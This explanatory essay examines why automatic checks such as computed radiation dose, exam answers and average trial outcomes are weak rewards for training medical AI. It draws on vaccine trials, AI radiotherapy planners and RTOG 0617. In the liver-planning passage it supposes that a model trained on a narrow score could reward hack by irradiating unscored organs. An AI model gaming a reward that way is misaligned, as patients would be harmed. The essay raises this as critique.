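The STEP trial tested a Merck HIV vaccine that used a modified cold virus to carry HIV genes into the body. The vaccine was meant to produce T cells, immune cells that can kill infected cells. Related vaccines had helped monkeys control a laboratory-made virus, and about three quarters of the vaccinated volunteers tested in STEP had the intended T-cell response. The trial began in December 2004 with a target of 1,500 volunteers, which the organizers doubled in 2005. In September 2007, Merck and its partners stopped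 the injections because the vaccine was not preventing infection.

The results were worse in later follow-up, with HIV infections in 49 of 914 men who had received the vaccine, compared with 33 of 922 on placebo. Chance could just about explain the overall difference, but the extra infections were concentrated in uncircumcised men and those who already had antibodies to the cold virus. The T-cell measurement had shown that the vaccine produced the intended response, but it did not show that the response would fail to protect people or that some might be at greater risk.

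### A vaccine that helps most people and harms some

Dengvaxia, Sanofi's vaccine against dengue fever, prevented illness on average. Dengue has four types, and a second infection with a different type is often more dangerous than the first, partly because antibodies from the first infection can help the virus enter cells. A vaccine that protects incompletely can therefore act like a first infection. An early trial in Thailand had already given reason to be cautious about antibody measurements. The vaccinated children had neutralizing antibodies against all four types but gained little protection against type 2.

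Phase 3 trials of Sanofi's dengue vaccine began in 2011 and included more than 30,000 children in Asia and Latin America. The first countries approved the vaccine in December 2015, and the Philippines began a school programme the following April that reached more than 800,000 children. In November 2017, about six years after the phase 3 trials began, Sanofi announced that the vaccine increased the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease before vaccination.

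Part of the delay arose because the researchers had not taken blood from most of the children before vaccination, so they did not know which of those children had already had dengue. They later worked this out from stored samples taken after vaccination, using a test that could distinguish past infection from the vaccine's effects. The table gives the share of children aged 2 to 16 who went to hospital with dengue over five years.

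| Before vaccination | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Had already had dengue | 0.75% | 2.47% |
| Had never had dengue | 3.06% | 1.87% |

At these rates, in a region where 80% of children have already had dengue, vaccinating everyone would cut hospital admissions roughly in half, from about 2.35% to 1.21%. A reward based on the average would score that as a clear success, even though the risk rose by more than 60% for the 20% of children who had not had dengue. A software developer who found a program failing on a fifth of its inputs could add a test for those inputs and run it again the same day. With Dengvaxia, researchers first had to discover which children to test separately, and by then hundreds of thousands had received the vaccine.

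### A vaccine whose targets an algorithm chooses

A cancer vaccine designed partly by an algorithm has now been through the main analysis of a phase 3 trial. Intismeran autogene, from Moderna and Merck, is an individualized treatment for people who have had melanoma, a skin cancer, removed by surgery. A laboratory compares DNA from the tumour and from healthy cells to find the tumour's mutations. An algorithm then chooses up to 34 mutations that it predicts will help the immune system attack the cancer, as Bancel (2023) explains in *One Medicine for One Patient*. Moderna makes an mRNA vaccine for that one patient. This took about six to eight weeks in the phase 2 trial, according to *Artificial intelligence for translational personalized neoantigen cancer vaccine development*.

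Moderna (2017) announced the first dose in a person on November 15, 2017. *Immune responses and immunotherapeutic approaches in the treatment against cancer* reports that a phase 2 trial enrolled 157 patients between July 2019 and September 2021. All received Keytruda, an established drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, and 107 also received the vaccine. Recurrence or death occurred in the vaccinated group at 56% of the rate in the Keytruda-only group (hazard ratio 0.56).

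Moderna's chief executive, Bancel, called the result statistically significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0266. A one-sided test counts only chance results that favour the vaccine. *Personalised neoantigen vaccines for precision oncology in Southeast Asia* gives the more usual two-sided value, 0.053, which is just above the 0.05 threshold for significance. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration discouraged the companies from seeking approval on the phase 2 data, according to BioSpace's *Moderna stock nearly doubles as Merck-partnered mRNA cancer vaccine meets Phase 3*.

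The phase 3 trial randomly assigned two thirds of its 1,137 patients to the vaccine with Keytruda and the rest to a placebo with Keytruda. The companies announced in August 2026 that it had succeeded. In October, Merck (2026) reported a hazard ratio of 0.58 for recurrence or death (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). After two years, 82.2% of patients in the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% in the placebo group. These are the companies' own figures, but the trial was double-blind, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* has accepted the results.

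The detailed result came eight years and eleven months after Moderna announced the first dose. It is strong evidence that the vaccine delays or prevents recurrence, but Merck says the data on overall survival are not yet mature. In the first six months, the hazard ratio was 0.99, so the vaccine appeared to do nothing, and a developer who rewarded designs on six-month results would have discarded this one. After the first six months, the hazard ratio was 0.42. A full course of nine doses takes about six months, which may explain the delay.

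The trial gives little feedback on the algorithm's choices. Of every 100 vaccinated patients, about 82 were well after two years, but about 70 would have been well on Keytruda alone. The vaccine therefore accounts for about 12 of the 82 successes, but nobody can identify those patients. A patient's survival also doesn't show which of the 34 mutations were good choices. DeepTech adds that no group in the trial received a vaccine with targets chosen by another method, so the result cannot show how much of the benefit came from the algorithm.

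A trial of the algorithm would have to compare two ways of choosing targets. If a better algorithm raised the share of patients who were well after two years from 82% to 85%, the trial would need about 2,400 patients per arm to detect the difference, according to the sample-size formula. The two arms together would have more than four times as many patients as the phase 3 trial.

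## Why is a computed radiation dose not proof of a good treatment?

Radiation therapy has the quick automatic check that vaccine development lacks. Before treatment, a computer can calculate how much radiation a plan would deliver to each part of the body, usually within minutes. Planners can discard a bad plan and try again without harming anyone. An AI model can therefore practise planning much as it practises programming. But the computer calculates only the dose. Patients want the tumour gone and their healthy organs uninjured, and predictions of those results are far less reliable.

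### How a plan is made

Planning starts with a CT scan, on which a doctor outlines the tumour and the organs around it, then adds a margin around the tumour to allow for movement and for cancer cells too few to see. Different doctors draw different outlines, and *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* describes this variation as a persistent weakness of prostate radiotherapy. Every later calculation depends on the outline, so a plan can give the target exactly the intended dose even when the target is badly drawn.

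The doctor then prescribes a dose in grays (Gy), which measure the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, and sets limits for the organs. Patients usually receive the total in small daily portions called fractions, which give healthy tissue time to repair itself. *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits for one patient with head-and-neck cancer, who needed 70 Gy to the main target. No point in or within 5 mm of the spinal cord could receive more than 45 Gy. The median dose in the left parotid, a gland that makes saliva, was to stay at about 16 Gy. The doctor wrote only "minimize" for the pharynx.

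The treatment machine sends in beams from several directions, and each beam consists of many small beamlets of adjustable intensity. Abrar, Jia and Chi (2026), in *A Machine-to-Machine Knowledge-Guided LLM Agent for Generalizable Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, describe two levels of optimization. At the lower level, software finds the beamlet intensities that give the smallest total penalty, roughly

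penalty = sum of weight × (dose − threshold)²

over all the places where the dose is on the wrong side of its threshold. At the upper level, a human planner chooses the weights and thresholds, looks at the resulting dose, changes some settings and runs the software again. This takes experience. For example, the squared penalty almost vanishes near the threshold, so a planner who wants 45 Gy usually has to ask for less.

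The planner judges the result using a dose-volume histogram, which has a curve for each organ showing how much of its volume receives at least a given dose. For a prostate prescription of 79.5 Gy, Abrar and colleagues required that less than 55% of the rectum receive at least 60 Gy and less than 20% receive at least 75 Gy. The histogram doesn't show where in the organ the dose falls, so two plans with the same curve can put the highest dose in different parts of the organ.

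### AI planners

These calculations meet nearly all the conditions for training on automatic checks. They are objective, repeatable, graded and fast enough. At five minutes per plan, a thousand computers could check 5.3 million plans in about 18 days. That is the number of attempts in R1-Zero's training.

Dongrong Yang, the lead author of the head-and-neck study, trained planners by reinforcement learning in a Duke University dissertation, *Developing Intelligent Reinforcement Learning Bots for Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* (2026). For breast cancer, the system used one agent per pixel to adjust a beam-intensity map and produced a plan within two minutes. The reward was based on changes in how fully and evenly the dose covered the target. For head-and-neck cancer, a single agent adjusted the settings in a hospital's planning software and took an average of 12.4 minutes per plan. Its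 reward balanced target coverage against the dose to organs. Its plans covered the target about as well as human planners' did, gave less dose to organs and varied less from patient to patient.

In their earlier study, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, written instructions and access to the planning software, without training it further. It planned treatments for 20 head-and-neck patients whom the hospital had already treated, and finished the example case in under five minutes. In its plans, the average median dose to the pharynx was 39.9 Gy, compared with 47.5 Gy in the human plans, and the left parotid received 19.2 Gy instead of 22.7 Gy. The maximum dose to the brainstem was slightly higher, at 24.6 Gy compared with 22.1 Gy.

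Part of the parotid result reflects a difference in priorities. When a parotid overlapped the target, doctors sometimes set no dose limit for it, and the human planners concentrated on other organs. The model reduced the parotid dose anyway. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the doctor wanted.

Even among dose measurements, a planner can improve one by worsening another. Yang and colleagues also ran the model without the part of the instructions that explained how the optimizer behaves. The highest dose in the plan fell slightly and the high dose fitted the main target slightly more closely, which are both normally improvements. But the maximum dose around the spinal cord rose from 44.5 Gy to 48.9 Gy.

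Abrar and colleagues combined the two approaches. They had previously trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a single prostate patient, and it then planned successfully for other patients. They gave another language model, GPT-4o, the final settings from 20 of the agent's successful plans as guidance. Each plan earned one point for every dose criterion it met, and the model had at most 20 steps.

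| Test cases | Score without guidance | Score with guidance | Steps without guidance | Steps with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prostate cases, 7 beams | 7.0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 18.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 prostate cases, 180 beams | 13.6 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| 10 starting points for one liver patient | 2.2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 20 | 5.3 |

The guidance helped, even with an organ that was new to the original agent. However, the liver test involved only one patient, and its four criteria covered only the target, the liver and the heart. A plan could score 4 out of 4 however much radiation it sent through the kidneys or the spinal cord. A model trained on that score could learn to reward hack by sending radiation through them.

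Other groups use the same kind of feedback. *Autonomous Radiotherapy Treatment Planning Using DOLA* (2025) tested a language-model planner on 18 prostate patients and found that adding reinforcement learning helped the planner reach good plans sooner. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) pairs a reinforcement-learning planner with a language model that revises the plan when a doctor asks for changes. All of these studies judged plans, and none tested whether patients lived longer or had fewer injuries.

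### Why a higher dose looked better

The dose itself can be converted into an estimate of its biological effect. In the standard model, a fraction of d grays leaves a proportion exp(−αd − βd²) of tumour cells alive. The constants α and β describe how sensitive the cells are, and the ratio α/β describes how much the size of each fraction matters. For n fractions, the model gives

biologically effective dose = nd(1 + d/(α/β))

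Radiobiologists usually take α/β to be about 10 Gy for tumours. The long-standing treatment for inoperable stage III lung cancer was 60 Gy in 30 fractions of 2 Gy, which gives a biologically effective dose of 60 × (1 + 2/10) = 72 Gy. Raising the total to 74 Gy in 37 fractions gives 74 × 1.2 = 88.8 Gy, which is 23% higher. The higher dose should kill more tumour cells, so fewer tumours should grow back.

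The formula also predicts more harm. With α/β at 3 Gy, a common value for slow-developing injuries to healthy tissue, the biologically effective dose also rises by 23%, from 100 to about 123 Gy. The formula cannot show whether the extra tumour control is worth the extra injury.

Earlier studies of patients suggested that higher doses improved survival. *Updates in Management of Unresectable Stage III Non Small Cell Lung Cancer* cites a study of radiation without simultaneous chemotherapy, in which five-year survival was 4% at 63–69 Gy, 22% at 74–84 Gy and 28% at 92–103 Gy. But patients who receive different doses can differ in other ways. In another trial, RTOG 9311, doctors gave the highest doses only to patients whose plans exposed less of the lung. Limiting lung exposure is easier when the tumour is small, and patients with small tumours tend to live longer regardless of dose.

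### RTOG 0617

The Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, an American research network, tested the higher dose, 74 Gy, in a randomized trial that began in November 2007. The patients all had inoperable stage III non-small-cell lung cancer and received chemotherapy. The trial also tested a drug, cetuximab, which did not improve survival. The organizers hoped to raise median survival from 17.1 to 24 months. In June 2011, the first planned analysis indicated that the higher dose was very unlikely to prove better, and they stopped assigning patients to it.

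| | 60 Gy | 74 Gy |
|---|---|---|
| Biologically effective dose to the tumour | 72 Gy | 88.8 Gy |
| Median survival | 28.7 months | 20.3 months |
| Alive after two years | 57.6% | 44.6% |
| Alive after five years | 32.1% | 23% |
| Tumour regrowth in the treated area within two years | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| Severe inflammation of the oesophagus | 5.0% | 17.4% |
| Deaths from treatment | 3 | 9 |

The five-year survival figures come from MDedge's *Standard-dose RT with concurrent chemo found superior for unresectable NSCLC*, and those for side effects and deaths from treatment from The ASCO Post's *Long term survival rates more than double previous estimates for locally advanced*. In the first full analysis, patients in the 74 Gy group died at 1.38 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.76). The difference in tumour regrowth could be due to chance, but there was no sign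 of the improvement the formula predicted. Quality of life also declined more with the higher dose, according to Healio's *Higher-dose radiation worsens quality of life among patients with NSCLC* (2015).

Poor planning does not seem to explain the result. In the typical 74 Gy plan, 99.3% of the target received at least 95% of the prescribed dose, almost the same as the 99.8% in the typical 60 Gy plan. More of the 74 Gy plans departed from the protocol, but the 60 Gy group still did better among patients whose plans met the main standards. Most plans in both groups would have passed an automatic check of target coverage.

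The Hospitalist quotes the lead investigator, Jeffrey Bradley, as saying when he presented the early results that the researchers had no clear explanation. By 2017, he thought the data pointed to radiation reaching the heart, according to *New survival benchmark set for patients with inoperable stage III NSCLC* (Meszaros, 2017). Patients with more of the heart exposed died sooner, even after statistical adjustment for other factors. *Risk Stratification by Combination of Heart and Lung Dose in Locally Advanced* found that higher heart and lung doses each predicted worse survival in other lung cancer patients. The trial protocol had encouraged doctors to stay within the dose limits for healthy organs but had not required it.

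Heart damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Lung cancer was recorded as the cause of about three quarters of deaths in both groups. If heart damage accounted for most of the difference, one would expect a larger share of deaths from other causes at 74 Gy, although doctors can misjudge the cause of death in someone with advanced cancer.

The longer treatment time is another possible explanation. At five fractions a week, 60 Gy takes at least 40 days and 74 Gy at least 51, and surviving tumour cells can multiply during the extra days. *Significance of overall concurrent chemoradiotherapy duration on survival outcomes of stage IIIB/C* links worse survival to treatment that lasts longer than 49 days. *Optimized radiotherapy to improve clinical outcomes for locally advanced lung cancer* cites a loss of 1.6 percentage points in three-year survival for each day beyond six weeks.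 At 51 days, that would be about 14 points, similar to the gap at two years in the trial. However, patients whose treatment runs late are often sicker already, so some of that loss probably has other causes. Regrowth also looks insufficient under the biological formula, because the tumour would have to recover about 1.5 Gy a day to cancel the 16.8 Gy advantage in 11 days, and radiobiologists usually assume less than 1 Gy a day.

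Radiation may also have harmed the patients' immune systems. *Higher Radiation Dose to the Immune Cells Correlates with Worse Tumor Control*, a later analysis of the trial's patients, found that those with a higher estimated dose to immune cells had worse tumour control and survival. Such harm could explain why the tumours did not respond as predicted. But much of the blood that carries immune cells passes through the heart and lungs, so patients with a high dose to one tend to have high doses to all three. The trial cannot separate the effects of heart exposure, treatment length and radiation to the blood, because it randomly assigned only the prescribed dose and 74 Gy increased all of them.

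*Effect of Standard vs Dose-Escalated Radiation Therapy for Patients With Intermediate-Risk Prostate* notes that higher doses improve biochemical control of prostate cancer, meaning that a blood marker of the cancer stays low. It describes RTOG 0126, a trial that randomly assigned 1,532 men to 79.2 or 70.2 Gy to see whether the higher dose would also help them live longer. The higher dose helped to control the cancer but made no visible difference to survival, with about three quarters of the men in each group alive after eight years.

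Dose measurements become more useful once researchers know which doses matter. A later analysis of RTOG 0617 compared an older way of shaping the beams with a newer one that can vary the intensity within each beam. NRG Oncology (2023), the research group that now runs the trial, concluded that doctors should use the newer technique because it lowers the risk of severe lung damage and reduces the radiation reaching the heart. A planner could now add a stricter heart limit to the automatic check, but the evidence for that limit did not exist in 2007.

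### Models of cure and injury

Instead of rewarding dose, a trainer could reward a prediction of what the dose will do. For tumours, the usual model is

chance of control = exp(−N × S)

where N is the number of cells able to regrow the tumour and S is the proportion that survives treatment. S equals exp(−α × biologically effective dose). Suppose that N is one billion and α is 0.3 per gray. At 72 Gy, about 0.42 cells survive on average, and the chance of control is 66%. At 88.8 Gy, about 0.003 cells survive, and the chance is 99.7%.

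The first prediction is close to the result in RTOG 0617, where about 69% of patients on 60 Gy had no recorded regrowth in the treated area after two years. The second is far above the 61% recorded at 74 Gy. Real models allow tumours to differ in sensitivity, which makes the predicted gain smaller. But without a term for regrowth or some other harm, no choice of N and α makes the formula predict worse control at a higher dose. An AI planner rewarded with this model in 2007 would have learned to choose 74 Gy.

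Models of injury to healthy tissue are mostly curves fitted to past patients. A common one is

chance of injury = Φ((D − D₅₀) ÷ (m × D₅₀))

D summarizes the organ's dose as one number, and D₅₀ is the dose that injures half of patients. The constant m sets how gradually the risk rises with dose, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For lung inflammation, one widely used fit uses the mean lung dose as D, with D₅₀ = 30.8 Gy and m = 0.37. The mean lung dose in RTOG 0617 was 16.5 Gy in the 60 Gy group and 18.9 Gy in the 74 Gy group, so the model predicts inflammation in about 10% and 15% of patients, respectively. Doctors recorded severe cases in 7% and 4%. The trial therefore does not support the predicted increase, although the comparison is rough because the model also covers milder cases, and the observed difference between the groups could be due to chance.

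To fit such a curve, researchers need the planned dose for each patient and a record of who was later injured. Planners avoid dangerous doses, so few patients provide data at the upper end, where the curve matters most. The body also moves and changes shape during treatment, so the organ may not receive the planned dose. Patients also differ in their sensitivity to radiation. *Artificial Intelligence in Urooncology* describes a model that used genetic data to predict late urinary injury after prostate radiotherapy, but its developers tested it on only 234 men.

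Injuries that take years to appear are the hardest to model. Among women treated for breast cancer in Sweden and Denmark between 1958 and 2001, each extra gray of mean heart dose raised the rate of serious coronary events by about 7%, and the added risk lasted at least 20 years. A model of that risk depends on data from people who were treated with equipment that hospitals have since replaced. Most patients with stage III lung cancer die before a slow injury could appear, so a low injury count can partly reflect early deaths. Better records would help, and *Protocol for the PROSECCA study* (Nailon, Noble and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to predict the results of radiotherapy using health data from a whole population. But even complete records cannot show the 20-year effects of a technique that doctors adopted last year.

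### When doctors choose the plan

Doctors can also judge a plan directly, using knowledge that the dose criteria leave out. In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* study by McIntosh and colleagues, doctors compared prostate cancer plans made by a machine-learning system with human ones, without knowing which was which. They did this first for 50 past patients and then for 50 new patients who would receive the chosen plan. Overall, they found 89% of the machine's plans acceptable and preferred 72% of them to the human plans, according to *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*. Median planning time fell from 118 to 47 hours.

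The doctors chose the machine's plan for 83% of the past patients but only 61% of the new ones. They did not know which plan came from the machine, so simple distrust of AI is unlikely to explain the drop. McIntosh and colleagues think that doctors judge differently when their choice affects a real patient's care. The human planners may also have worked harder on plans that someone would receive. Either way, a model trained on choices about past patients would have learned from preferences that changed when the treatment was real.

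Later studies have mostly continued to measure the plans. For instance, the automated prostate workflow from 2025 produced plans that differed from human plans by no more than human planners' plans differ from each other. Matching human planners is a reasonable standard for saving time, but it cannot show that the machine's plans are better for patients.

A direct test would randomly assign patients to machine or human plans and follow them for years. Suppose human plans cause a serious late injury in 10% of patients and machine plans in 8%. With the same 80% power and 5% threshold as in the vaccine example, the trial would need about 3,200 patients per arm. Each plan would take minutes to compute, but the researchers would have to wait five or ten years for the injuries to appear.

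## Does skill learned in mathematics and code carry over to medicine?

The wait for medical feedback would matter less if a model could learn to reason on mathematics and code and then apply the skill to medicine. Models have learned much about medicine from the textbooks and journals in their training data. A model that reasoned well enough might use that knowledge to choose a vaccine or radiation plan, and developers would need little medical feedback to train it. The way human doctors learn gives this idea some support, since they don't need millions of attempts to learn to treat patients.

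### How far improvement spreads

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. On the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic's staff set, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model in November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

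These measurements all come from programming and AI research, not medicine. In those fields people can often see within hours whether a step worked, and a Claude model did the grading in both cases. The measurements are still evidence that models also improve at some tasks without a simple pass/fail test. Anthropic concedes that large gaps remain in choosing goals, and that nobody knows whether current training methods can close them.

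Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects progress to be more uneven. In *Verifiability* (2025), he writes that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward. Any other skill has to come from imitation, which he considers weaker, or from "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". In a later talk, whose transcript he posted as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he added that much depends on what developers choose to train. He attributes GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to the large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added, though some people took it as a sign of greater general intelligence. He also thinks developers can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of models judge writing. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*,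 a rumoured "universal verifier" from OpenAI, which would have extended training with automatic rewards to every field, had not appeared by spring 2026.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, doubts that AI's abilities will all arrive at the same time. According to the summary of his July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), the recent leaps came from tasks with automatic checks, and there is little theory of how a model would become superhuman at anything else. An AI learning to run a café by the same method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés. In the interview itself, Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from training to a brilliant graduate, who would still start in an entry-level job because some experience takes years to build. Many copies of a model could pool their experience, but they cannot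 learn from events that have not happened yet, such as the late injuries from a new radiotherapy technique.

Ord and Karpathy both allow for some transfer, so the dispute is about how much to expect. Karpathy's chess example illustrates a difficulty in measuring transfer. A new model may do better on medical questions because it reasons better, or because its developer trained it on more medicine.

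### Reasoning about written cases

The cleanest test is to train a model on mathematics alone and see what else improves. Huan and colleagues did this in 2025 with a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters. The gains carried over well to other subjects when they used reinforcement learning, but the model often lost general abilities when they trained it to imitate written solutions. They also examined more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that excelled at mathematics had not improved to a similar degree in other areas. Their tests covered subjects such as science questions, coding and planning, so the experiment supports the transfer of reasoning but provides little evidence about patient care.

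Medical comparisons are less controlled. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI grades against criteria written by doctors, the reasoning model o3 scored 60% in 2025, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4o. But the models differ in much more than their training on mathematics and code.

Results on triage, the task of deciding how urgently someone needs care, are mixed. In May 2025, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* reported how well 16 ChatGPT models sorted 45 written cases into emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best score was 78%, by o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI had specialized for mathematics, science and code. Its lead is what one would expect if reasoning transfers, but accuracy did not rise overall from older to newer models. Reasoning models did get better at recognizing cases that needed only self-care.

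Later models still make serious mistakes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They averaged 63.6% accuracy when the prompts imposed an exam-like format and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages, so the format accounts for some of the reported failures. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency and made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.

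Over roughly the same period, models went from solving a few percent of the SWE-bench programming problems to solving nearly all of the solvable ones. Triage scores did not rise comparably in these studies. This may be partly because doctors disagree about how urgent a case is, which makes a perfect score unattainable. The studies also used different cases, so their percentages can't be read as a trend.

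### When the patient has to supply the facts

Whoever writes up a medical case has already done some of a doctor's work by deciding which facts to include. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's first words and such a written case the "preformulation gap". It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. Most of the information needed for a diagnosis was therefore available through conversation, if the doctor asked for it.

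Written tests tend to blend three parts of medical skill. Knowledge is having the facts, reasoning is drawing the right conclusion from the facts in a case, and judgement is deciding what to ask and whether to act before the answer is known. Mathematics and programming problems give a model plenty of practice at reasoning, but competition problems give it little practice at judgement because they normally contain everything needed to solve them.

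In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary people fare when they have to give an LLM the facts themselves. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine having the illness described in up to two of ten written scenarios. Participants had to name the relevant medical conditions and choose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

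| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

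The control group did better than the people with AI help at naming a relevant condition (1.76 times the odds), and the two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. Even alone, the models were much better at naming a condition than at choosing the level of care, which they got right 56.3% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing.

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they read the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, though seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who did not mention how bad the pain was, where it was or how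 often it came, and the chatbot missed the gallstones. The participants had all these details in writing, which real patients do not.

The next drop was larger, from about 69% in the conversations to under 34.5% in the final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

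If people cannot tell good medical answers from bad ones, their approval is a weak reward for training. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three about the same.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models they tested was trained to reason at length as current models are. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. The first loss looks easier to reduce than the second because a model can ask for missing details. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version.

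More information about the patient can help a model a great deal. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 simulated emergencies, and adding a conversation with the patient cut underestimates of urgency by 79.7%, with no change in the model's reasoning ability. However, the conversations were also synthetic, and a simulated patient may volunteer details that a frightened real one would not. A model also has to revise its assessment when new facts arrive, but *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models stay fixed on the patient's initial complaint.

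Two other recent evaluations point to the same weakness in gathering and combining information. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric consultations, the best language models scored higher than human experts on diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriate treatment, but lower on professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). On objective measures of clinical competence, the strongest medical model trailed trainees by 27 percentage points. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) found that models averaged 67.1% on medication safety but 57.3% on planning a patient's discharge from hospital, which requires combining a long record with the patient's wishes and several further steps of care.

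*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) traces the problem to training. A model learns to continue the text in front of it, which does little to teach it to notice what is missing. That explanation is plausible, but developers could still train a model to ask better questions if they had a good way to reward them. Simulated patients are an obvious candidate, but when Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with GPT-4o playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did well in different scenarios from the human participants.

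### Facts that nobody has observed

Suppose that a model had perfect judgement and a patient who answered every question. It would still have only the evidence that people have collected. Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, A and B:

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

If A and B predict the existing data equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Better reasoning can help by showing that the existing data favour one hypothesis after all, but it cannot separate two hypotheses that agree on everything measured so far.

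In 2007, an excellent reasoner might have distrusted the early evidence for giving lung cancer patients 74 Gy and recommended a trial, but it could not have worked out the result of that trial, RTOG 0617. It might also have advised taking blood from every child before vaccination with the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia, but measuring the added risk required following the children for years.

Astronomy has an example of sound reasoning that only observation could confirm or refute. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but that planet did not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity correctly explained the irregularity in 1915, more than half a century after Le Verrier's proposal. Medical questions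 are often narrower, and a trial can settle many of them in a few years, but a plausible mechanism can mislead doctors as well as astronomers.

Better reasoning could still greatly reduce testing by improving the choice of what to test. If a model raised the share of phase 1 drug candidates that win approval from one in ten to three in ten, developers would need to start trials of about three candidates per approval instead of ten. Those candidates would still have to go through trials in people, and late side effects would take just as long to appear.

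## What do models learn when exam answers and fixed rules are the check?

A program can check answers to some medical tasks without waiting to see how a patient fares, because people have already decided which answer is correct. An exam question has a marked answer, a dose formula gives one number, and a hospital rule specifies what to order when a blood test comes back low. Developers can train models on these tasks much as they do on mathematics, but the models learn only the part of medicine that these checks cover.

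### Exam questions

An early demonstration came from Microsoft Research. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MED-RLVR*, trained a small model with 3 billion parameters on 10,178 questions from medical licensing exams. One question describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has burning urination but no fever. It asks for the best treatment and offers five drugs and "none of the above". The marked answer is E, nitrofurantoin. The model wrote out some reasoning and then a letter. It earned 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the required format. (The optimizer was PPO, an older relative of GRPO.)

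The researchers compared this model with a copy trained to imitate the marked answers. The two did about equally well on new questions from the same source, but the model trained with rewards scored about 8 percentage points higher on 818 health questions from a different test. Zhang and colleagues credit its reasoning. This is plausible, but the copy had learned to give a letter immediately, so some of the gain may come simply from having room to reason. The results are also limited to multiple-choice questions.

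Multiple-choice questions make lucky guesses common. With six options, a blind guess earns the reward one time in six, and a group of eight blind guesses includes at least one correct answer 77% of the time. Like other random errors, these undeserved rewards mostly cancel out over many questions.

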